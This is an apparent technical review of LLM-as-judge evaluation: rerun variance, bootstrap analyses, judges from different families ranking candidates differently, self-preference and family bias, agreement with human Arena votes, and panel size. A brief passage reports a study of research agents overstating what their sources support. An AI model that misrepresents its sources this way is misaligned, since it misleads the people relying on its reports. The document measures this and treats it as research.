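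A judge can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without any reasoning, and dropped several other instructions, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the more repeatable judge distinguished fewer answers. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of zero. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges with caching disabled and found a milder form of this in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, which were highly consistent between runs but strongly biased by answer order. Ayyagari's main experiment always showed the baseline's answer first, so order bias could have shifted the win rates without causing any flips.

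### Why rankings move less than verdicts

Flips in opposite directions largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts. Suppose a judge prefers a candidate's answer with probability *p* and the baseline's otherwise. Two runs then differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), while the variance of one verdict is *p*(1 − *p*), or half the flip rate. If flips on different prompts are independent, the standard deviation of a win rate over *n* prompts is

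$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{flip rate}}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0494}{2 \times 500}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

for Gemini on Arena-Hard. This is an upper limit, because a flip to or from a tie moves the win rate only half as far. The gap between two candidates has a standard deviation of at most about 1 point, so Gemini should rarely reverse gaps of several points.

Gemini's rankings were indeed fairly stable. The same candidate came first in all ten runs, and the top three and top five always contained the same candidates. No candidate switched between beating the baseline and losing to it. The visible rank changes were between candidates with similar scores, such as Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B on AlpacaEval. By the same formula, Gemini should reverse their 0.3-point gap in up to about a third of runs, close to the four in ten described earlier.

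Between Yorke's first two runs, the outcome changed on 105 prompts, but the changes mostly cancelled out, with 56 favouring the candidate and 49 the baseline. The candidate's score moved only from 52.8 to 54.0. A shift of about a point can still matter in a crowded ranking. The candidate came 11th, 7th and 11th in three identical runs when scored alongside 27 other models by Arena-Hard's own method.

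Ayyagari also reports top-K instability, the share of pairs of runs in which the top K candidates differ, ignoring their order. Gemini's instability was zero for the top one, three and five. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three changed in 51% to 62% of pairs, depending on how one exact tie is broken, and its top five changed in 38%. Sonnet 4.6's top three was stable, but its top five changed in 53% of pairs. All four judges kept the same candidate in first place throughout.

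A rate above 50% can come from just two candidates swapping places. If two candidates each take third place in five of ten runs, the top three differs in 5 × 5 = 25 of the 45 pairs of runs, or 56%. Similarly, Haiku's top five changed in 36% to 56% of pairs although it flipped only 0.13% of its verdicts, because two candidates were almost tied for fifth place and a handful of flips was enough to swap them. Top-K instability therefore depends on whether the cut-off falls between two close candidates as well as on how noisy the judge is.

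### Separating prompt noise from judge noise

The ten runs all used the same prompts. To estimate how much the order would also depend on the choice of prompts, Ayyagari used a two-level version of the paired bootstrap:

1. Redraw the benchmark's prompts at random, using the same draw for every candidate.
2. For each drawn prompt, pick one of the judge's ten recorded runs at random.
3. Recalculate the scores and check whether the higher-ranked candidate of each neighbouring pair is still ahead.

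After 20,000 repetitions, a pair counts as resolved if the higher-ranked candidate was ahead in at least 95% of them. This is a one-sided test. Raising the threshold to 97.5%, to match the usual two-sided test, adds at most one unresolved pair per judge. The second step uses a single run because leaderboards typically have each answer judged only once. An earlier version of the study averaged all ten runs in this step, which removed most of the judge noise it was meant to measure.

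Ayyagari then repeated the calculation with one source of variation at a time. The table shows how many of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved.

| Benchmark and judge | Prompts vary | Judge's runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
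| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Between two and seven of the nine pairs are unresolved, and the choice of prompts alone accounts for nearly all of them. Adding judge noise makes one more pair unresolved in one of the seven rows and none in the others. On its own, judge noise can leave up to four pairs unresolved, but the choice of prompts would leave most of these unresolved anyway. The combined standard deviation is also smaller than the sum of the two separate ones, because it is the variances that add. If the choice of prompts gives a gap a standard deviation of 2 points and the judge gives it 1 point, the total is √(2² + 1²), or 2.24 points.

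Even Haiku, by far the most consistent of the four judges, left seven Arena-Hard pairs unresolved, as many as any other judge. The counts depend on which ten models are compared, and more pairs would be unresolved if the models were more closely matched.

### If the candidates answer again

A full repeat would also generate new answers, a source of variation that Ayyagari's experiment excludes. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this variation on 99 recent programming problems, where a program checks each solution. They ran 16 models five times each and still could not tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Even unlimited reruns would narrow the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, because there was little randomness to average out. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five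 times on about 80% of the problems.

This seems to conflict with Wang's finding that randomness in the answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, randomness typically contributed more than twice as much to the standard error. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues' 14% describes the uncertainty in one model's score, which depends heavily on how hard the chosen problems are. Wang measured the gap between two models on the same questions, where shared difficulty cancels out but the randomness in each model's answers remains. A ranking depends on gaps, so repeating the candidates' answers may help considerably more than the 14% figure suggests. Zhou and colleagues also used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, which reduces randomness.

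Newer results follow a similar pattern. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) reports five extra runs of a configuration called Astra Max on each of 29 tasks. Differences between runs of the same task accounted for about a third of the variance in its single-run scores. Variation of this size didn't change which configuration came first or how the configurations divided into two tiers, but it did change the order within each tier.

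### Changing the judge

Replacing the judge changed Ayyagari's rankings more than rerunning the same judge did. Kendall's tau between two Arena-Hard rankings from the same judge averaged between 0.90 and 0.98, but it was 0.69 for the least similar pair of runs. The table shows the agreement between different judges.

| Judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
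| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | – |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | – |

A tau of 0.42 means that the judges put about 13 of the 45 pairs of candidates in opposite orders. With only ten candidates, that tau is not significantly different from zero. Even replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge reversed about five pairs, so updating a judge can change the ranking when the candidates stay the same.

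A serious caveat to the Arena-Hard figures is that Ayyagari limited candidates' answers to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), which cut off about 13% of them on that benchmark. Judges may differ in how harshly they treat an unfinished answer, so the limit could have raised or lowered the measured agreement. It barely affected AlpacaEval, where agreement was higher.

### Fifteen expected orderings

Ayyagari also picked 15 pairs of candidates, each with an expected winner, and checked whether the judges agreed. Seven expectations came from how developers position their own models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro above Flash-Lite. Two came from newer models replacing older ones, four from public leaderboards, and two from Ayyagari's own judgement.

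With Gemini as the judge, 12 of the 15 orderings held in all ten runs. Only eight held in every run with every judge that had data for the benchmark. The table shows how many of the ten runs reproduced each of the other seven.

| Expected order | Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash above Flash-Lite | AlpacaEval 2 | 10 | 0 | 9 | – | Judges disagree |
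| Claude Opus 4.5 above Opus 4.1 | Arena-Hard | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Judges disagree |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B | Arena-Hard | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Judges disagree |
| Claude Opus 4.5 above Haiku 4.5 | Arena-Hard | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | One judge varies |
| Llama 4 Maverick above Llama 3.3 70B | AlpacaEval 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | – | One judge varies |
| Qwen3-235B above Qwen3-Next-80B | AlpacaEval 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | All judges contradict it |
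| Claude Opus 4.5 above Qwen3-235B | AlpacaEval 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | All judges contradict it |

The causes in the last column are Ayyagari's, and some fit better than others. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1, the three Claude judges were split almost evenly across their own runs, which looks more like a near-tie than a real disagreement with Gemini. The judges disagree most clearly about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat Qwen3-235B in every run that it judged and in none of the Claude judges' 30 runs. This could be favouritism or a difference in how judges treat cut-off answers.

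When every judge contradicts an expectation, the expectation may be wrong. Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B even after Ayyagari adjusted for answer length. The result for Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B is less clear, because Opus's answers were 43% shorter on average. On prompts where each model's answer was about as long as the baseline's, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus.

The number of reproduced orderings falls from 12 to eight partly because a single reversal is enough for an ordering to fail, and each additional judge adds ten runs. One reversal was enough for the ordering of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to fail. If an ordering only has to hold in most of each judge's runs, the number falls less, from 13 with Gemini alone to ten with all the judges. Ayyagari chose the 15 pairs, so these counts don't estimate how often published comparisons would fail. An ordering that holds in every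 run may still fail on new prompts.

### A different mix of questions

A bootstrap redraws prompts from the existing benchmark, so it keeps roughly the same mix of questions, but the benchmark's designers could reasonably have chosen a different mix. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested how much the mix matters on five benchmarks with fixed correct answers and no language-model judges.

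Zheng and Yang looked for questions on which some model families did better or worse than their general ability would predict. Test designers call this differential item functioning (DIF) and check exam questions for it across groups of people. Zheng and Yang kept the half of each benchmark's questions with the smallest differences between families, while preserving the balance of subjects and difficulty. They chose the questions using models from one set of uploaders and rescored models from another set, so no model was scored on questions that its own results had helped select.

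Halving a test would reverse the order of some models with close scores, whichever questions were kept. Zheng and Yang therefore also made 1,000 random halves of each benchmark with the same balance. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed by the selected half | Reversed by a typical random half |
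|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the selected half reversed more of the close pairs than a random half did, by 17 to 29 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, close pairs kept their original order only slightly more than half the time. Yet the overall rankings barely changed, with a tau of 0.90 to 0.95 between the original and selected versions.

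Part of the effect is unrelated to differences between families, since close pairs from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than they did with random halves on those four benchmarks. The size of the effect also depends on the adjustment for ability. A different statistical model reduced the excess for pairs from different families to between 7.5 and 23.1 points, but it stayed significant on the same four benchmarks.

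No family consistently gained from the selected questions, and Zheng and Yang do not argue that these questions make a better test. A family may do unusually well on some questions because it has a real strength that the benchmark should measure. But when two models are less than a point apart, the choice of which strengths to include can decide which one ranks higher.

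## Why do judges from different model families rank models differently?

Ayyagari's rankings changed more when a different model judged the candidates than when the same model judged them again. Judges differ in how strictly they mark everyone and in which candidates they favour, but only favouring some candidates can change the order.

### Harshness and leaning

Suppose several judges grade every candidate's answers. The average score that judge *j* gives candidate *c* is a sum of several parts:

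$$\text{score}_{jc} = \mu + b_c + a_j + \gamma_{jc} + \text{noise}$$

Here μ is the overall average, $b_c$ is how far the candidate stands above or below it, and $a_j$ is how lenient the judge is. The term $\gamma_{jc}$ is the judge's leaning, or how much higher it scores this candidate than the other terms predict. Statisticians call this an interaction.

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
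| Judge 1 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Judge 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

Judge 2 marks 2 points lower on average and also puts B above A. The lower marking alone would give scores of 7, 5 and 3, in the same order.

With no leaning, Judge 1 would give A a score of 8, the sum of the overall average (6), A's standing (+1) and the judge's leniency (+1). It gives 9, so its leaning towards A is +1. By the same calculation, its leaning towards B is −0.5, and Judge 2's leanings are −1 towards A and +0.5 towards B. A leads B by 0.5 points on average. Judge 1's leanings add 1.5 points to that lead, making it 2, while Judge 2's subtract 1.5, putting B ahead by 1. A judge reverses a pair when its leanings favour the weaker candidate by more than the average gap, so a small leaning can swap neighbours in a list but not the first and last candidates.

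These leanings are measured relative to the panel. With two judges they are always equal and opposite, so the table can't show which judge is unusual. A preference that every judge shares becomes part of the candidate's term and looks like quality.

When judges compare two answers instead of grading them, their harshness doesn't affect win rates, because each comparison awards exactly one win, split evenly if the answers tie. A judge that returns more ties pulls win rates towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps between models but doesn't reverse them. If two judges' win rates rank a pair of models in opposite orders, the cause is either a judge's leaning towards one of the models or noise.

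### What judges lean towards

Judges differ in their style preferences. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured five judges' preference for longer answers on a scale where zero is neutral. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers (+0.24 to +0.44), GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12). A model that writes long answers would therefore tend to rank higher with a Gemini judge than with a Claude judge. Formatting affected all five judges more than answer order did, and they mostly preferred formatted text to plain prose. Because they shared this preference, it would make their rankings differ only to the extent that its strength varied, and the strength varied widely, from 0.10 to 0.76.

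Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 can recognise their own text with some accuracy, and that as models were trained to do this better, their preference for their own text grew in step. Models from different companies can also resemble each other. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favour "student" models related to them, such as those trained on the judge's output.

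Training a model to have a particular character can also change how it judges. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges with different characters scored the same stories differently, although they favoured stories from their own family only slightly.

### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested how much these leanings matter for a ranking of real systems. Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their predictions and analysis before collecting the main verdicts. The data came from an LMArena release of 140,000 conversations collected between April and July 2025. In each "battle", a user saw answers from two anonymous systems and voted for one. Han and Kim kept single-question battles with a clear winner, chose nine systems that had met often enough, and had five judges re-judge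 4,000 battles among those systems. Each judge saw every battle in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, the result was recorded as a tie.

The researchers expected judges to disagree with voters on many individual battles but still rank the systems similarly. They measured agreement on battles with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8 between the judges' rankings and the voters' ranking.

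| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Pairs reversed (of 36) | Own-provider preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | +19.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | −13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | +12.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | +17.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | −3.9 |

The median kappa was 0.22, as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.72). Leaving out GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, raises the median tau to 0.78, which is still below the threshold. Luna reversed 15 of the 36 pairs, compared with an average of 18 for a random ordering.

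Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or the setting explains its result. Claude Haiku 4.5 also ran without reasoning and matched the voters well, so turning reasoning off does not always make a judge perform badly, though Luna may depend more on reasoning.

Han and Kim's registered plan included a sixth judge, an open-weight model, but they dropped it after seeing the results of the three Claude judges. They say this was because they had not opened the hosting account it needed. They also changed the rule for majority votes, which none of their predictions used, and did not run one planned comparison.

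The last column of the table compares each judge with the voters. For each provider, Han and Kim calculated how much higher the judge scored that provider's systems than the voters did. They then took the figure for the judge's own provider and subtracted the average for the other providers. The Opus judge, for example, scored Anthropic's systems 10.1 points higher than the voters did and Alibaba's 19.0 points lower. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judges ranked it fourth.

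A judge's provider is a poor guide to which systems it will favor. Anthropic's Haiku scored Anthropic's systems 10.4 points lower than the voters did, while OpenAI's Luna scored them 24.5 points higher. All five judges scored the Mistral and Alibaba systems lower than the voters did.

Collecting more verdicts did not correct these leanings. Han and Kim compared 33 pairs of systems directly, and in 23 of them voters clearly preferred one system, giving it at least 60% of the votes. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts per pair and checked how often each judge favored the same system as the voters. Haiku and Flash-Lite did so reliably with only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while samples of the human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. Sonnet, Opus and Luna never became reliable on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with the largest samples available.

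### When a second judge agrees

A publisher without human votes might check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs, using the three low-cost judges. Precision is the share of a judge's significant conclusions that match the voters', and coverage is the share of pairs that yield a conclusion.

| Source of the conclusion | Precision | Coverage |
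|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Flash-Lite | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Luna | 7 of 14 | 61% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 35% |

Requiring judges to agree raised average precision from 80% to 90%, which confirmed another of the study's predictions. The whole gain came from removing Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree with each other didn't improve precision, because both made the same single mistake. Requiring either of them to agree with Luna left a conclusion on only eight of the 23 pairs and lowered precision slightly below that of the better judge alone.

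The check can therefore screen out a bad judge, but it greatly reduces coverage. It can't confirm a conclusion, because a publisher who sees Haiku agree with a second judge can't tell whether that judge is more like Flash-Lite or Luna. The evidence for the gain is also thin, because it comes from one unreliable judge and 23 pairs. Han and Kim did not test agreement between larger models from different providers.

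### Separating family preference from quality

A judge may score its own family highly because it is biased or because that family is better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show that the usual way of measuring family preference conflates the two. They had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from the same four families. Every judge assessed every pair on 194 prompts in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts, and no judge assessed its own answers.

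The usual measure of a judge's preference for its own family compares its support for that family with its support for the others. This overstated the Qwen judge's preference because Qwen was also the strongest candidate. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the possible wins and gave the other three families an average of 46.0%, a difference of 16 points. The corrected measure compares different judges' support for the same candidate. The other three judges gave Qwen 54.4% on average, so its own judge favoured it by only 7.6 points.

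| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Usual measure (points) | Corrected measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

(Llama's last figure differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

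The earlier formula shows what goes wrong. In a balanced set of comparisons the judge's term is zero, so judge *j*'s average support for candidate family *c* is $0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$. The candidate terms sum to zero, and so do the leanings along each row and column. With four families, the average of the other three cells is therefore minus one third of the family's own value, and for family *f* the two measures come to

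$$\text{usual} = \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff}), \qquad \text{corrected} = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

The usual measure contains $b_f$, the family's strength. Yi's judge looked unbiased on it only because Yi was the weakest candidate. Across the four families, the measure correlated at 0.95 with candidate strength.

All four corrected figures are positive, with an average of 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Awuni and colleagues checked this against human labels in case their measure still missed some difference in quality. Two annotators agreed on the better answer, or on a tie, for 266 of 400 pairs, and adding those labels did not reduce the family effect. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Removing the Qwen judge lowered the average to 3.7 points, and the average ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 across 72 versions of the analysis.

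Judges may prefer answers from their own model family partly because those answers are more familiar. On average, a judge assigned each word fragment in its own family's answers about twice the probability it assigned to those in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this in their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

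Many of these judges were also unreliable. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for Gemma. Random inconsistency can't explain a rate above 50%, because the earlier formula for random flips, 2*p*(1 − *p*), never exceeds one half. Gemma was mostly choosing whichever answer came first. Counting these cases as ties removes the order bias but also hides any family preference in them, so the 6.7 points could be an underestimate.

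When one judge on a panel shared a model family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced across the four families. Any change of judges would cause some of this difference, since removing one family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Each outcome compares two models on a single prompt, so 18.5% is not the share of ranking positions that would change. All the models were non-proprietary and dated from 2024.

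The corrected comparison gives a different view of Han and Kim's newer judges. Han and Kim measured every judge against the same votes, so subtracting one judge's figure from another's removes the voters from the comparison. Flash-Lite scored Google's systems about 11 points higher than the other four judges did, a clear sign of family preference. Luna scored OpenAI's systems about 13 points lower than the others did. The three Claude judges together scored Anthropic's systems about 4 points lower than the two outside judges did, but only because Luna scored those systems so highly. Compared with Flash-Lite alone, the Claude judges look 13 points too generous, so one outlier can reverse the estimate when there are so few judges.

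### Do models favour their own answers?

When judges prefer their own answers, it is similarly hard to separate bias from quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models and found that stronger ones often favour themselves more. Some of this preference may be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with a known correct answer, where a judge that prefers its own correct answer to a rival's wrong one is not biased. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) instead compared judges' scores with trusted "gold" judgements of each answer's quality.

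These corrections can make a large difference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 51% of self-preference findings remained significant after a correction for the judge's general performance.

Arena's *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published on 30 September 2026, compared models' choices with human votes and found that models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of its battles, for instance, a 70% increase would mean that the model chose them in 68%. According to Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026 for this analysis, and most also favoured models from their own family.

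The same analysis found that the judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voters. Some of the apparent self-preference could therefore be a preference that all the judges share. If every judge rates a certain kind of answer higher than people do, a model that writes such answers will seem to favour itself. Comparing each model's verdicts on its own answers with other models' verdicts on the same answers would separate self-preference from shared preference, just as the corrected measure does for families.

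### How many reversals would chance produce?

Two judges with the same preferences would still rank some pairs of models in opposite orders, because both rankings contain noise. If the true gap between two models is one standard error, a judge puts them in the right order 84% of the time. Two judges with independent errors then disagree about the order with a probability of 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 27%. For a gap of three standard errors, this probability falls to 0.3%. Nine neighbouring pairs with gaps of one standard error would produce 2.4 reversals on average from noise alone. A count of reversals therefore shows little about how judges' preferences differ unless it is compared with the number expected from noise.

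Han and Kim simulated judges that agreed with voters as often as the real ones did, but whose disagreements were spread randomly across the systems. Every real judge's tau, including Luna's, was within the range these simulations produced. With only nine systems and about 120 battles per pair, tau is too coarse to show whether a judge's disagreements with voters are random or systematic.

Counting only statistically significant disagreements is more informative. Voters had a clear preference on 23 pairs. Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 of them, and seven of those conclusions contradicted the voters. If Luna shared the voters' preferences and differed only by noise, each pair would have at most a 2.5% chance of a significant contradiction, so we would expect fewer than one among the 23.

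The same reasoning applies to two judges without any human votes. A pair is contested if the two judges reach significant conclusions in opposite directions. Haiku reached a significant conclusion on all 23 pairs and Luna on 14. They agreed on eight of those 14 and contested the other six. If two judges have the same leanings, the chance that a given pair is contested is at most 2 × 0.025², or about 0.1%, when the candidates are exactly equal, so noise can't plausibly explain six contested pairs.

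A publisher with the individual verdicts can also estimate directly how many reversals would occur by chance. A program swaps the two judges' verdicts on each prompt with a probability of one half, then rebuilds both rankings and counts the reversals. Repeating this a thousand times shows how many reversals to expect if it makes no difference which judge gave which verdict. If the judges gave scores instead of comparisons, the program should first subtract each judge's average score to remove differences in harshness. Rerunning a single judge, as Ayyagari did, gives too low a baseline for this purpose, because two judges may disagree on many prompts without favouring any candidate overall, and reruns of one judge leave out this disagreement.

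### When judges agree

Judges from different families sometimes produce nearly the same ranking. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models on HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases in which a model must propose hypotheses from inconclusive evidence, such as accident records. A reference set of hypotheses, taken from the original expert documents, competed as a sixteenth entry. Seed 2.0 Pro and MiMo-V2-Pro each judged the whole contest.

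Tau between the two judges' rankings was between 0.75 and 0.90 in each of the benchmark's six fields, and an entry's rank differed by 1.17 places on average between them. Both judges put Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, Claude Opus 4.6 second, GPT-5.4 third and Kimi K2.5 last. They agreed on only 66% of individual comparisons, but most of those disagreements cancelled out in the rankings.

The order was probably so stable because most of the models were far apart in the overall ratings, which span more than 360 points under the first judge. The two judges ordered only 8 of the 120 pairs differently. They disagreed on half of the 14 pairs that the first judge had placed within 30 points of each other, but on only one of the other 106, which involved the reference hypotheses. With a different set of 16 models, all within 30 points of each other, the same judges might have produced two very different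 rankings.

The two judges also came from different model families than the candidates, which were from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families. A judge's bias toward its own family therefore could not have directly affected the order.

Wide gaps likewise explain some of the agreement in Han and Kim's study. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs, but these were the pairs on which voters had a clear preference.

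When only one judge has ranked the models, a second judge is less likely to reverse the order of two models if the gap between them is wide. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) used GPT-5 to score how far research agents overstate what their sources support, from 1 (not at all) to 5. On the largest of its four question sets, Gemini Deep Research averaged 3.27 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1.93. To reverse that order, another judge's scores would have to shift the difference between the two averages by more than 1.3 points in Gemini's favour.

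Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.36, much closer to Sol. The two 95% intervals don't overlap, so the gap probably isn't noise. But the intervals don't account for the judge's bias, and the judge comes from the same family as the system it ranks higher. A second judge from a third family would be a useful check on this pair, but it matters less for the comparison with Gemini.

### What human votes can establish

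Human votes provide a common reference for comparing judges that no model family produced. They can show which judge best predicts the preferences of a particular group of people. Han and Kim use votes from 2025 by Arena users who asked a single question and preferred one of the two answers. A judge that predicts these votes well may not predict the preferences of accountants or doctors.

One person's vote is weak evidence of which answer most readers would prefer. If 70% of readers would prefer one answer, a judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a randomly chosen voter only 70% of the time. In Arena's analysis, the voter agreed with the judges in only 60.6% of the battles where all twelve judges chose the same answer. The judges may share a bias, or many of those battles may be matters of taste that split people almost evenly.

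Han and Kim found that all three low-cost judges disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, but all three would also disagree with the voter when the vote itself was unusual. Averaging many votes per pair removes most of this noise. Across the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one, so unusual votes probably account for much of the disagreement on single battles.

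Averaging preferences doesn't make them a measure of correctness. The two larger Claude judges agreed less with voters than Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may put more weight on correctness and less on presentation, but they didn't test this. Arena also distinguishes preference from correctness, and in July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes.

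Experts are a better reference for specialized work, but they are expensive and do not always agree. Zhong and colleagues collected 1,500 expert comparisons across three fields, with two or three annotators in each. Tau between the experts' ranking and the main judge's was 0.97 in financial analysis but only 0.53 in biomedical science. The biomedical result could reflect a weak judge or too few expert comparisons, and the data can't show which.

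A disagreement between judges and voters therefore doesn't settle who is right. The voters' ranking, which puts Claude Opus 4 seventh, better predicts what Arena users would choose. Neither the votes nor the judges' verdicts show whether Claude Opus 4 also gives less accurate answers than the six systems above it.

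## Does combining several judges settle the order?

Because one judge may favour some candidates, many evaluators average the verdicts of a panel of judges. Suppose candidate A leads B by 4 points on the average of three judges. This lead may be good evidence of how A and B compare under those three judges, but it is weaker evidence of how they would compare under other judges of the same kind, such as next year's models.

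### Named judges and judges in general

Statisticians call the judges fixed when a claim covers only the judges used, and random when it covers the wider group they represent. A longer test reduces all of the uncertainty if the judges are fixed, but if they are random, some remains however long the test is, because another three judges would have had different leanings.

Suppose that the gap between A and B varies from judge to judge with an SD of 3 points. Averaging over *J* judges leaves a standard error of at least

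$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{J}}$$

With three judges, the standard error can't fall below 1.7 points, however many prompts the evaluator adds, so the minimum detectable effect (MDE), at 2.80 standard errors, can't fall below about 4.9 points.

Even this floor is too low in practice, because it assumes that the evaluator knows the SD. Three judges provide only three gaps to estimate it from, and these can easily lie close together by chance. The standard correction, which uses the *t* distribution, raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 4.30 standard errors, and the MDE to 5.65 standard errors, or 9.8 points.

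| Judges | Smallest standard error | Smallest MDE, SD known | Smallest MDE, SD estimated from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Radiologists face the same choice when they compare two kinds of scan. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) plan a study to detect a difference of 0.05 in diagnostic accuracy between two types of MRI. Six radiologists would need to read 170 cases and five would need 213, but with three, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any claim about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and limiting the claim to those readers.

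A study's conclusions can depend on whether they are meant to apply only to its own judges or to judges in general. *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* used five readers and found some differences in image quality that were significant for those readers but not for readers in general. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) shows that a study with human annotators needs enough different people, as well as enough documents and judgements.

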